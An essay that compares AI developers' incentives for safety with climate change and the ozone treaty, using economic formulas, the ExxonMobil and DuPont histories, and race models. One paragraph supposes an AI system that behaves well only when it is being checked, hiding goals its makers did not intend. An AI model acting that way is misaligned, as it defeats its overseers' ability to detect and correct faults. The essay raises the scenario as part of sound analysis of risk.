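# Do the powerful actors who build AI share an interest in safety? A comparison with climate change

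## The claim that those who build AI want it to be safe

A handful of private companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many AI researchers, including several who run these companies, think a sufficiently advanced system could cause a global disaster. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again asked for shared limits on what they build.

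Preventing an AI disaster depends partly on engineering and partly on incentives. Climate change is a familiar example of bad incentives, because a company that burns fossil fuels keeps the profit while other people suffer nearly all of the damage. Some people argue that AI should be easier to manage, because an AI disaster would also harm the firms, funders and governments behind the technology.

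The strongest form of the claim is that nobody gains from loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Chief executives would not benefit from market share if they were dead, nor would governments benefit from military power if they no longer made any decisions. The claim therefore does not require the builders of AI to be generous, only that they want to stay alive and notice problems early enough to fix them.

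### Rohin Shah's case

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, stated this view clearly in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he put the chance that AI would not cause human extinction at roughly 90%, even if the people then most worried about it did no further work. He said while giving the number that it felt far too confident. The figure covers only extinction caused by AI systems that work against humans in pursuit of their own goals, and excludes harm that people deliberately use AI to cause.

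Most of Shah's optimism came from the pace he expected. He thought that if AI improved gradually, systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would have time to learn from the failures. He expected developers to correct the cause of a failure rather than patch the symptoms and release the system again, partly because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He also pointed to the large amount of research that followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept releasing the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, since the benefits outweighed the harm.

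Shah's interviewers asked whether competition would push developers to go ahead despite safety failures. He doubted it. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons because a nuclear power gains something from being able to destroy its enemy, whereas an AI that destroyed the enemy would destroy its maker too. He was somewhat more worried about the United States and China both believing that the first to build advanced AI would win everything. Even then, he expected the prospect of extinction to make both sides more careful, and he doubted that there was a point at which either side would have won the race.

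He put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. He said that historical studies of how people have handled new technologies could also change his mind, as could closer study of how AI researchers respond to problems.

By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but not the default outcome. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. He still expected developers to foresee many of the problems and deal with them. He took very little reassurance from the good behaviour of current models, because the problems that first worried him arise once a system reasons in ways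 its overseers cannot follow.

When the host, Robert Wiblin, asked whether AI companies were adversaries of people who worry about safety, Shah said it was better to think of them as "apathetic". He said that they do care, and that DeepMind has long paid for a safety team it did not need to have. But Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change made for safety can interfere with requirements that nobody was thinking about. A company therefore manages only a few safety improvements at a time. He also favoured outside auditors, partly because they don't share the biases of people inside a company.

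Shah was speaking for himself, but as an employee who knew the firm closely and had reason to think well of it. His account seriously qualifies the original claim. A company can sincerely want to avoid disaster and still leave a useful precaution undone for a year, because the precaution competes with speed, languages and other priorities.

### Why a dangerous technology should be unattractive

A broader argument applies to any unsafe technology, such as flying. People fly only if they think the journey is worth the risk of dying in a crash, so on average they are better off even though some of them die. Aircraft therefore do not make the world worse, because the people in danger chose to board. Accidents can make the world much worse only if they mainly harm people who do not use the technology, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. The more a product endangers its users, the fewer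 of them will want it and the more they will pay engineers to improve it.

The argument is weaker when a technology gives its user an advantage over a rival. In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. It accepted that some would crash. One crashed in 1968 in Greenland, without a nuclear explosion. Greenland was Danish territory, and Denmark had declared itself free of nuclear weapons. The United States eventually acted on its interest in safety and relied on missiles and submarines instead, but by then Denmark had carried part of the risk for years.

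Developers can also be reckless when they would suffer the harm themselves. If AI threatens everybody's life, fully informed developers have good reason not to race, so the danger comes mostly from what they do not know. Nobody can easily predict what a widely used AI system will do over decades. A tax or a liability rule can correct a harm that falls on other people, but it does little when a company has misjudged a danger to itself. That problem calls for research and testing, which can show the company what it has missed.

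Shah's hope that developers will fix the problems they see could also fail because developers don't know whether a fix has worked. Suppose an AI system learns to behave well whenever someone is checking, without adopting the goals its makers wanted. Engineers train away each fault as it appears, complaints fall, and customers and regulators are satisfied, but the underlying cause remains. Everyone in this example cares about survival, but the firm believes it has solved the problem, and the cheap fix is more profitable this year. The strength of this objection depends on how easy it is to tell a real repair from a cosmetic one, which researchers still dispute.

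### The case that companies will do too little

In the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review advised by representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful about company incentives. They describe a market failure. Many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties, and a private company has less reason to pay to prevent harm that is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Their example is an AI tool that produces intimate images of a real person without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the tool.

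Competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. It is uncertain how much the law helps, since responsibility for a harmful output may lie with the company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it or the person who typed the request, and the harm may occur in a different country from all of them. Bengio and colleagues write only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised". They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on the long-term effects is limited so far.

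Shah and Bengio's team disagree less than they seem to. Shah was talking about extinction, which no company would survive. Bengio and colleagues cover a much wider range of harms, many of which hurt other people while the company that built the AI carries on as before.

### Working out what an actor will spend

A few terms from economics help clarify the disagreement. Suppose one household in a building of ten flats, each worth $300,000, cooks on a faulty gas stove, and a fire would destroy all ten flats. The damage to the neighbours is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. The household's share of the harm, the part of the total expected damage that it would bear itself, is one tenth.

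Now suppose the residents discuss a sprinkler system for the whole building. Sprinklers would be a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A household that enjoys the protection but lets the others pay is free-riding. A lower risk of global disaster is also a public good.

How much will an actor spend on safety? Write H for the total harm if the accident happens, Δp for the fall in its probability that one more unit of safety brings, and s for the actor's share of the harm. A purely self-interested actor keeps spending until the last unit of safety costs

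s × Δp × H.

Society would want the actor to behave as if s = 1 and keep buying safety until the last unit costs Δp × H. In the building, H is $3 million. If a new stove lowers the chance of a fire by one percentage point, it is worth $30,000 to the residents together and $3,000 to the household that has to buy it. If the stove costs $10,000, the household will keep its old one, even though the residents together would gain from the replacement.

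If an AI disaster killed everyone, the builders of AI would die too. In the formula, a chief executive's s would be minute, because the executive would lose one life out of more than eight billion. But H would be so large that s × H, the executive's own life, would still matter enormously to that executive. This differs from fossil fuels, where the harm an oil company itself suffers from warming is tiny next to its profits. Even so, a selfish founder might accept a one in ten chance of death for a nine in ten chance of vast wealth and power, but would refuse if everyone else's death counted as a personal loss. Shared danger therefore gives the builders a real reason to be careful, but a weaker one than society needs them to have.

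A small Δp can remove the incentive as completely as a small s. If all ten households have faulty stoves, a household that replaces its own removes only about a tenth of the danger. Similarly, a developer that slows down while its rivals carry on may barely reduce its own risk. Formal models of an AI race start from this situation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, models a danger that falls on all the competitors alike, unlike a standard externality, which falls on an outsider.

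### Different harms, different shares

There is no single value of s for "AI risk", because the builders stand in a different place for each kind of harm.

The shared-interest argument is strongest for extreme cases of loss of control, because an AI that permanently escaped human control would harm its developers too. The argument is weaker for smaller failures. If a system breaks into another company's computers, that company has to repair the damage, and the developer may suffer nothing worse than embarrassment.

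AI developers usually bear only a small share of the harm from misuse. Frauds and cyberattacks rarely target the company whose model the attacker used. The most extreme kinds of misuse come closer to a shared danger, because an engineered pandemic could infect the developer's own staff.

Everyday errors, such as bad advice, mostly hurt users and the people they deal with. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models these errors, not catastrophes. In the model, one provider supplies an AI system to several competing firms. Travel agencies, for example, might use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because the agencies will pay more for a system that causes them less trouble.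 But it does not collect the full value of the improvement, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or the market as a whole.

In the model, by contrast, an agency that cuts its losses from errors can take sales from its rivals, and competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. This result counters the idea that competition always erodes safety, but it depends on the buyer being harmed by the fault and on Tsoy's assumption that extra safety work does not make the system less useful. Agencies take harm to outsiders into account only when it leads to a fine or damages their reputation.

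Job loss and the concentration of power fit the shared-interest argument worst, because both can happen when the technology works exactly as intended. An employer who replaces staff with AI pays part of the saving to the developer. If AI concentrates power, developers or governments may well be the ones who hold it. For these actors, s can be close to zero or even negative, because they gain from the same change that harms other people.

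*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 specialists on 24 AI risks. Over three rounds, participants could see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave the greatest responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch between vulnerability and responsibility produces misaligned incentives.

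The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe within five years. If organisations carried on as they were, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, the highest of all. With practical precautions in place, five risks stayed above 10%, including unemployment and inequality, and the centralisation of power. These estimates are beliefs, not observed frequencies. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage of a similar order to institutions and rights. A developer could come through many such events with its staff and revenue intact, so those who build AI would not necessarily share the harm.

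### Four questions to ask of any actor

Whether an actor's self-interest points towards safety, and how far the actor follows it, comes down to four questions.

1. **Who bears the harm?** This is the question of s. The answer can differ within one company, since shareholders, managers and engineers do not all lose the same things. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), managers at AI firms probably face incentives that favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety.

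2. **Does one actor's restraint lower that actor's own risk?** This is the question of Δp. Holden Karnofsky, then on the staff of Anthropic, thought that the effect would be small. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that if everyone concerned about AI risk left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because others would eagerly fill the gap. The argument suits a company that wants to stay in the race, which is a reason to check it and no proof that it is wrong.

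3. **What does the actor believe about the risk?** A danger that an actor does not believe in cannot restrain it. Karnofsky said that some developers do not believe in the risks and that others may simply accept them. Some leaders do appear to believe. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay from October 2026, points out that heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and dates those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei to 2013. The essay also notes that Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried.

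4. **What did the actor do when safety was costly?** A warning costs little, and a delayed product or a lost contract costs a good deal. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, pressed this point in September 2026 after the heads of several labs called for a slowdown. As Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported, he replied that labs that want to slow down can do so without anyone else's approval.

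## Climate change and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels warms the planet. Both kinds of gas last a long time and do harm far from where people release them, and no country can solve either problem alone. Yet countries have cut their emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals by more than 95% under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising after the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty meant to limit them.

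### Who pays for a tonne of carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne released in Texas warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne released in Dhaka. The damage also lasts for centuries. Barrett explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that the oceans take centuries to come into balance with the air, and that even gradual warming would raise the sea by several metres over many centuries as Greenland's ice melts.

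The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in today's money, that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does across all countries and future years. Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, estimate it at $1,367. Their estimates of the damage from warming are about ten times the conventional ones.

An oil company bears very little of this cost. Suppose that it earns one ten-thousandth of the world's income, or about $11 billion a year, and suffers the same fraction of the damage. A tonne of carbon dioxide that costs the world $1,367 then costs the company 14 cents. Burning a barrel of oil releases a little over 0.4 tonnes, so it does nearly $600 of damage, of which the company bears six cents. The company sells the barrel for tens of dollars. If the true social cost were ten times smaller, the company would still bear one ten-thousandth of the harm, or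 about half a cent per barrel.

The delay further weakens the company's incentive. Bilal and Känzig discount future losses at 2% a year, so $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today. A company that expects an 8% return on its investments would count it as less than five cents.

The company would also gain little by leaving its oil in the ground, because other producers would sell more of theirs. It therefore has almost no selfish reason to cut emissions.

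A large country, by contrast, bears a substantial share of the damage from its own emissions. Bilal and Känzig estimate that each tonne costs the United States $226 and the European Union $216, or about 17% and 16% of the global cost of $1,367. Other countries still bear most of the damage, but the total is so large that avoiding a sixth of it may be worthwhile.

### What ExxonMobil knew

The record of what ExxonMobil understood about the danger of its product is unusually clear. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that the company's researchers wrote or co-wrote between 1982 and 2014. Twelve of these documents contained testable forecasts of global temperature, sixteen in all. ExxonMobil's scientists built or ran the models behind twelve of the forecasts, usually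 with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

The team compared each forecast with the warming that followed. Ten of the sixteen (63%) matched it within the margin of error. Several forecasts came from the same graph, and when the team counted each graph or table once, ten of twelve (83%) matched. The forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for models from universities and governments.

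Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with the errors from assuming that the temperature will not change. A perfect forecast scores 100%. ExxonMobil's forecasts averaged 67%, and those from its own models averaged 72%. The academic and government models averaged 69%. The forecasts that the climate scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

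The company's scientists got other things right too. They told managers that warming would overwhelm any natural slide towards an ice age. They typically estimated that human-caused warming would first be detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected this warming.

In public, however, the company cast doubt on the science. A 1988 memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty". In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

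Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to read their account of the company's motives with care. But the forecasts are in public archives, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. ExxonMobil's scientists also published some of the forecasts in journals, so the company's public statements contradicted research that was already partly public.

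ExxonMobil had a large financial interest in preventing climate regulation. Its scientists had estimated how much carbon people could still release while keeping warming below 2°C. If governments enforced such a limit, the company might have to leave some of its oil unsold. Supran and colleagues found no sign that it warned investors about this risk.

Accurate knowledge of a danger does not make a company careful when other people will suffer the harm, as they do in most misuse of AI.

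### The damage a large country does to itself

Bilal and Känzig argue that the largest economies bear some of the damage from their own emissions, although people often describe climate change as a pure externality. A self-interested country should cut every tonne of emissions that costs less to avoid than it would cost in damage at home, so how much it should cut depends largely on the size of that damage.

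Earlier studies mostly estimated the economic damage from warming by measuring how a country's economy changed in years when that country was unusually hot. Bilal and Känzig looked instead at years when the whole world was unusually hot for natural reasons, such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They predicted each year's global temperature from the years before it and treated the difference between the predicted and actual temperatures as a shock. Then they tracked income per person for ten years after each shock, using data from 1960 to 2019.

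They found that a global temperature shock of 1°C lowers income per person by more than 10% at its worst, in both the United States and the European Union. Local heat had a much smaller effect, which they could not reliably distinguish from zero. Their explanation is that heatwaves, droughts and storms become more common when the whole planet is warm, but are only weakly related to one country's average temperature.

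They used these results in a model of economic growth to calculate the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, then compared it with the costs of different ways to cut emissions in the United States. Some cuts to emissions from electricity and transport cost nothing, while pulling carbon dioxide out of the air costs more than $240 a tonne. They concluded that the United States would gain by eliminating 86% of its emissions by 2050 even if no other country did anything. The figure for the European Union was 84%.

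Under the older method, a tonne of emissions does only $22 of damage to the United States, and eliminating about 30% of emissions would be worth the expense. Eliminating 23% would be worth it even if warming did no harm, so by the older estimates the country has almost no selfish reason to act on climate.

The new estimates are much less certain than a figure like 86% suggests. Bilal and Känzig urge caution because the margins of error are wide. Sixty years of data contain few large shocks, so coincidences could distort the estimates. For example, 1973 was unusually warm and also brought an oil crisis. The study adjusts for oil prices and recessions, but with so few shocks, no adjustment can fully separate the effects of heat from those of other events. A hot year caused by El Niño may also do different damage from slow warming that gives people decades to adapt. The European result is also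 less reliable because Bilal and Känzig had no comparable European schedule of costs and used the American one.

Even if the estimates are right, they give only the largest economies a strong reason to cut emissions on their own. Denmark produces roughly 0.4% of the world's output, so its proportional share of the damage would be only about $5 for each tonne it released.

### Why the interest has not produced action

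One reason the United States has not cut its emissions unilaterally, even if doing so would make it richer, is that nobody had this estimate when the country made its main decisions about climate. When American officials considered the Kyoto Protocol in the late 1990s, prominent economists were telling them that it would cost far more than it was worth to Americans. If Bilal and Känzig are right, the officials misjudged their country's interests rather than knowingly sacrificing them.

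Another reason is that a country's decisions depend on who fights for or against a law, not only on whether the country as a whole would gain. Suppose that a climate law would save each of 340 million Americans $50 a year, or $17 billion altogether, and would cost ten energy companies $1 billion a year each. The country as a whole would gain $7 billion a year. But few people will write to a senator about $50, whereas each company could spend $100 million fighting the law and still save a lot of money if it won. The companies also know that the law would hurt them, and they already have lobbyists.

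*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a comparison of the two treaties by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), gives an example of how such groups can shape a debate. An early analysis by the Clinton administration found that Kyoto would add between $70 and $110 a year to the average family's energy bill. An industry-funded study estimated a cost of $2,700 per household and 2.4 million lost jobs. Sunstein thinks the industry figures were wildly inflated, but they received a lot of publicity. The government's own Department of Energy also expected much higher energy prices than the early analysis had, so the doubts did not come only from industry.

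Similarly, a country might gain from stricter AI safety rules, but the companies that would have to pay for them might persuade it not to adopt them. Some of these companies already spend money on elections. However, small, organised groups do not always oppose regulation. The largest producer of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer eventually supported a treaty to limit them.

### How DuPont came to support a treaty

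The American company DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that these gases drift upwards and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Other researchers had recently linked the loss of ozone to skin cancer. DuPont's first response was much like ExxonMobil's. A senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", and the industry ran a publicity campaign against it.

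American consumers took the warning seriously anyway and soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. This was easy because few people needed the sprays. In 1978 the government banned CFCs as the propellant in most sprays. US production of aerosols containing CFCs fell by nearly 95%, at little cost.

The ban had already taken away part of American producers' CFC business, so they had less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for replacements. They still fought further restrictions in the early 1980s. But by 1986 they had made good progress on safe substitutes, and scientists had reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont came out in favour of an international freeze on emissions, and later promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

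Sunstein says the reasons for this change remain unclear. DuPont probably worried about its reputation, and CFCs were not especially profitable. The company also had a good chance of selling the replacements, because American companies were ahead of their foreign rivals in developing them. DuPont warned that a treaty needed wide membership, since production would otherwise move to countries that had not signed. That warning fits a company that wanted to sell substitutes worldwide without competition from cheap CFCs.

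The behaviour of British industry supports the commercial explanation. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was one of the largest CFC producers, and Britain earned a good deal of foreign currency from CFC exports. The British government led the opposition to strict controls, and European officials accused the Americans of scaremongering. After the treaty, ICI recognised that it too could make money from substitutes. By 1990 the European Community was pressing for a clear timetable to eliminate CFCs. The evidence of danger had also grown stronger by then, so commerce may not be the whole explanation. But ICI and DuPont had access to the same science, and they disagreed for as long as their commercial interests differed.

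### What the United States expected to gain

The American government was also divided at first. The Reagan administration was generally sceptical of environmental rules, and its budget office opposed strict controls on CFCs while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supported them. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then concluded that preventing future deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, by either the industry's estimate or the EPA's.

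Without controls, the agency expected more than five million Americans to die by 2165 of skin cancer caused by ozone loss. If countries halved their use of CFCs, it expected about 200,000 deaths. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for aggressive action. The treaty negotiated in Montreal required a 50% cut by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut that the United States wanted and the freeze that the Europeans preferred. The Senate later approved it unanimously.

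Sunstein compares the expected costs and benefits of the Montreal Protocol with those of the Kyoto Protocol. The figures in the table cover only the United States and are in billions of dollars. The Montreal figures, in 1985 dollars, come from the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Treaty and who carries it out | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net result |
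|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The United States could expect about $170 in benefits for every dollar it spent on the Montreal Protocol if everyone took part, and about $65 if it acted alone. It could expect only about four cents in benefits per dollar from Kyoto, partly because Kyoto required nothing of China, India and other developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that the treaty would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

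Sunstein concludes that in both cases the United States followed its own perceived interest. A conservative Republican president championed the ozone treaty. Under a Democratic president, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left out developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Sunstein thinks a rough sense of who would pay and who would benefit was enough to lead senators to this vote, and he does not claim that they studied the figures.

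The estimates can be questioned. The Environmental Protection Agency may have wanted the ozone treaty to look good, and its result depends on giving considerable weight to deaths more than a century away. But the treaty would still have been worthwhile if its benefits had been dozens of times smaller, and it also cost less than expected.

The Kyoto figures are more doubtful. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate of the American cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade permits to pollute. In a reply to Sunstein, the environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) argued that nobody can meaningfully apply this kind of analysis to climate change. Economists also disagreed about whether Kyoto's costs would exceed its benefits for the world as a whole. Sunstein's figures show a global loss of between $119 billion and $242 billion, while Barrett (1998), in *Political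 Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that the total benefits should exceed the costs if countries cut emissions as cheaply as possible. These disputes matter less for explaining what the United States did, because its government acted on what it believed at the time.

The United States could not have protected itself from ozone loss for long by acting alone. The Environmental Protection Agency expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 with no controls anywhere, by 10.4% if only the United States cut CFCs, and by 1.9% with the treaty. By 2100, the losses would have been 50% with no controls, 49% with American cuts alone, and 1.2% with the treaty. American cuts would have made little difference by then because other countries would have been using far more CFCs. The cuts would therefore have been worth their cost in the early decades but done almost nothing in the long run, which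 gave the United States a strong reason to bring in everyone else.

### How the ozone treaty brought in other countries

Many countries had less to gain from the treaty than the United States. Skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly threatens people with pale skin, so the governments of India and China had less reason to worry. They also pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. If they stayed outside the treaty, factories could move there and keep making CFCs.

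The treaty dealt with this partly by penalising outsiders. Members could not trade with non-members in CFCs or in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A threat like this works only if other countries believe it, since a trade ban also hurts the country that imposes it. Members never had to use the ban, and Barrett argues that governments believed the threat because members would have lost business to factories abroad if they had not carried it out.

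The treaty also gave poorer countries incentives to join. They could increase their use of CFCs up to a limit for ten years before they had to cut it, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund that covered the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund had received $2.27 billion by 2007. With these payments, a poor country could join without losing anything and avoid the considerable losses that the trade ban imposed on countries outside the treaty.

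Kyoto had no comparable penalty. Under rules that its members drew up in 2001 but never made binding, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country could demand a more generous limit for that period before agreeing to it, or miss the target again. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. Other countries had targets so lenient that they met them easily. Russia, for example, only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by 30% when its economy collapsed.

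Sunstein explains the difference between the treaties mainly by how much each country expected to gain, while Barrett puts more weight on how the ozone treaty rewarded members and threatened outsiders. Each explanation is probably right for different countries. The United States and several others cut their use of CFCs before the treaty required it, so they did not need a threat. Poorer countries had little reason to act until the treaty gave them one.

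### Why climate negotiators could not copy it

Some economists have proposed a similar penalty for climate change. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* describes a "climate club", whose members would cut emissions and impose trade penalties on countries that refused to join. Barrett doubts that trade penalties would work as well for climate change as they did for ozone. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but nearly every product takes energy to make, and two identical products from the same country may have caused very different emissions. A penalty severe enough to change a whole economy could also start a trade war, so other countries might doubt that it would be imposed.

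The ozone problem was narrower in other ways. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, and engineers could replace the chemicals one use at a time. A panel that included industry experts advised governments on which replacements were ready. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), also by Barrett, explains that this arrangement encouraged invention, because a company that developed a good substitute could expect governments to ban the chemical it replaced.

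Another difference is that ozone loss hurts every country to some degree, whereas gradual warming benefits some and harms others. Some estimates suggested that American farmers would gain. Barrett notes that catastrophic climate change, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, would resemble ozone loss in harming most countries.

It also helped that people could see the ozone problem. By 1987 the hole over Antarctica had grown to the size of the United States, and most people understood what skin cancer was. In the blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change*, act65 (2025) argues that countries usually find it easier to cooperate as the damage mounts and holding out becomes less rewarding. This may not happen with AI, because one developer cannot easily see how careless another has become, and the first disaster might leave no chance to respond. The ozone hole fits the claim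 about mounting damage well, but climate change has so far fit it less well, since emissions have kept rising while the damage has become easier to see.

Perhaps the most unusual advantage was that the companies selling CFCs were also the best placed to sell the replacement. A refrigerator keeps food cold with either chemical, so DuPont could give up CFCs and keep its customers. An oil company that gives up oil has to enter a different business, where its wells and refineries are worth little. AI developers resemble DuPont in one way, because the companies that build the most capable systems also employ many of the people who know how to make them safer, so strict rules might hurt these companies less than their smaller rivals. But DuPont knew that its substitute was safer and did the same job, and no AI developer can yet say that about its next model.

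## Racing when every contestant would suffer the disaster

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study whether AI companies would race each other into danger even if they would be among the victims of a disaster. In some of their models the shared danger stops the race, and in others it makes no difference.

### A race between two firms

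Suppose two firms compete to build a powerful AI system, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each firm can race, or hold back and take more care. If both do the same, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. A disaster would cancel the prize and cause each firm a loss of D. The chance of disaster is 2% if neither firm races, 20% if one does and 22% if both do.

Let D be 40. If both firms hold back, each has a 98% chance of avoiding disaster and then an even chance of winning the prize, so its average winnings are 49. The 2% chance of losing 40 subtracts 0.8, leaving each firm with an expected payoff of 48.2. The table gives the other cases, along with the results for a disaster ten times as bad.

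| What the firm does | What its rival does | Payoff if D = 40 | Payoff if D = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 48.2 | 41 |
| Races | Holds back | 72 | 0 |
| Holds back | Races | −8 | −80 |
| Races | Races | 30.2 | −49 |

When D is 40, a firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even after counting its own loss from the disaster in full. Both firms therefore race and expect 30.2 each, although they could expect 48.2 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

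When D is 400, a firm whose rival holds back gets 41 by holding back too and nothing by racing. But a firm whose rival races loses 80 by holding back and only 49 by racing. Each firm now does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. If both firms hold back, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both race, even though each is then 90 worse off than if both had held back.

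*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reports that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both favoured a pause if every competitor paused too. That preference fits both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because in either game firms prefer everyone pausing (48.2) to everyone racing (30.2). To tell which game they are in, one would have to know whether a company whose rivals had stopped would stop too, as in an assurance game, or take the lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

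With these probabilities, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when D passes about 172, but a firm should hold back even if its rival is racing only when D exceeds 1,950. The thresholds are so far apart because starting a race against a careful rival raises the chance of disaster by 18 percentage points, while joining a race already under way raises it by two.

Between the two figures, each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. At D = 400, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 43% likely to do so. At D = 1,000, 11% is enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists this kind of trust as one of five things that help competitors cooperate. The others are a large gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a small gain for a firm that cheats, and a large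 loss when nobody cooperates. All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time.

A shared disaster causes the large loss when nobody cooperates, but it can also increase the loss for a firm that cooperates alone, which discourages cooperation. In the table, raising D from 40 to 400 makes mutual racing 79.2 worse for each firm and holding back alone 72 worse.

Askell and colleagues consider assurance games easier to solve than prisoner's dilemmas, because any change in payoffs or trust that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the reverse. They also expect cooperation to be easier when the same firms meet repeatedly, since a firm that cheats can expect retaliation later.

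### When one firm is more optimistic

Firms act on the probabilities they believe. Suppose an optimist puts the chances of disaster at a tenth of those above: 0.2%, 2% and 2.2%. Even with D at 400, the optimist expects 49.1 if both firms hold back and 90 if it races alone. If the rival races, the optimist expects to lose 8 by holding back and gain 40.1 by racing. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. D would have to reach about 2,700 before the optimist would match a rival's restraint.

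One optimistic firm can be enough to start a race. If the other firm believes the original, higher probabilities and knows what the optimist thinks, it can see that the optimist will race. It would then lose 80 by holding back and 49 by racing, so it races too, even though it believes the race has a 22% chance of ending in disaster. More evidence of danger would not change the worried firm's behaviour unless it raised D to 1,950. The same evidence could stop both firms if it persuaded the optimist.

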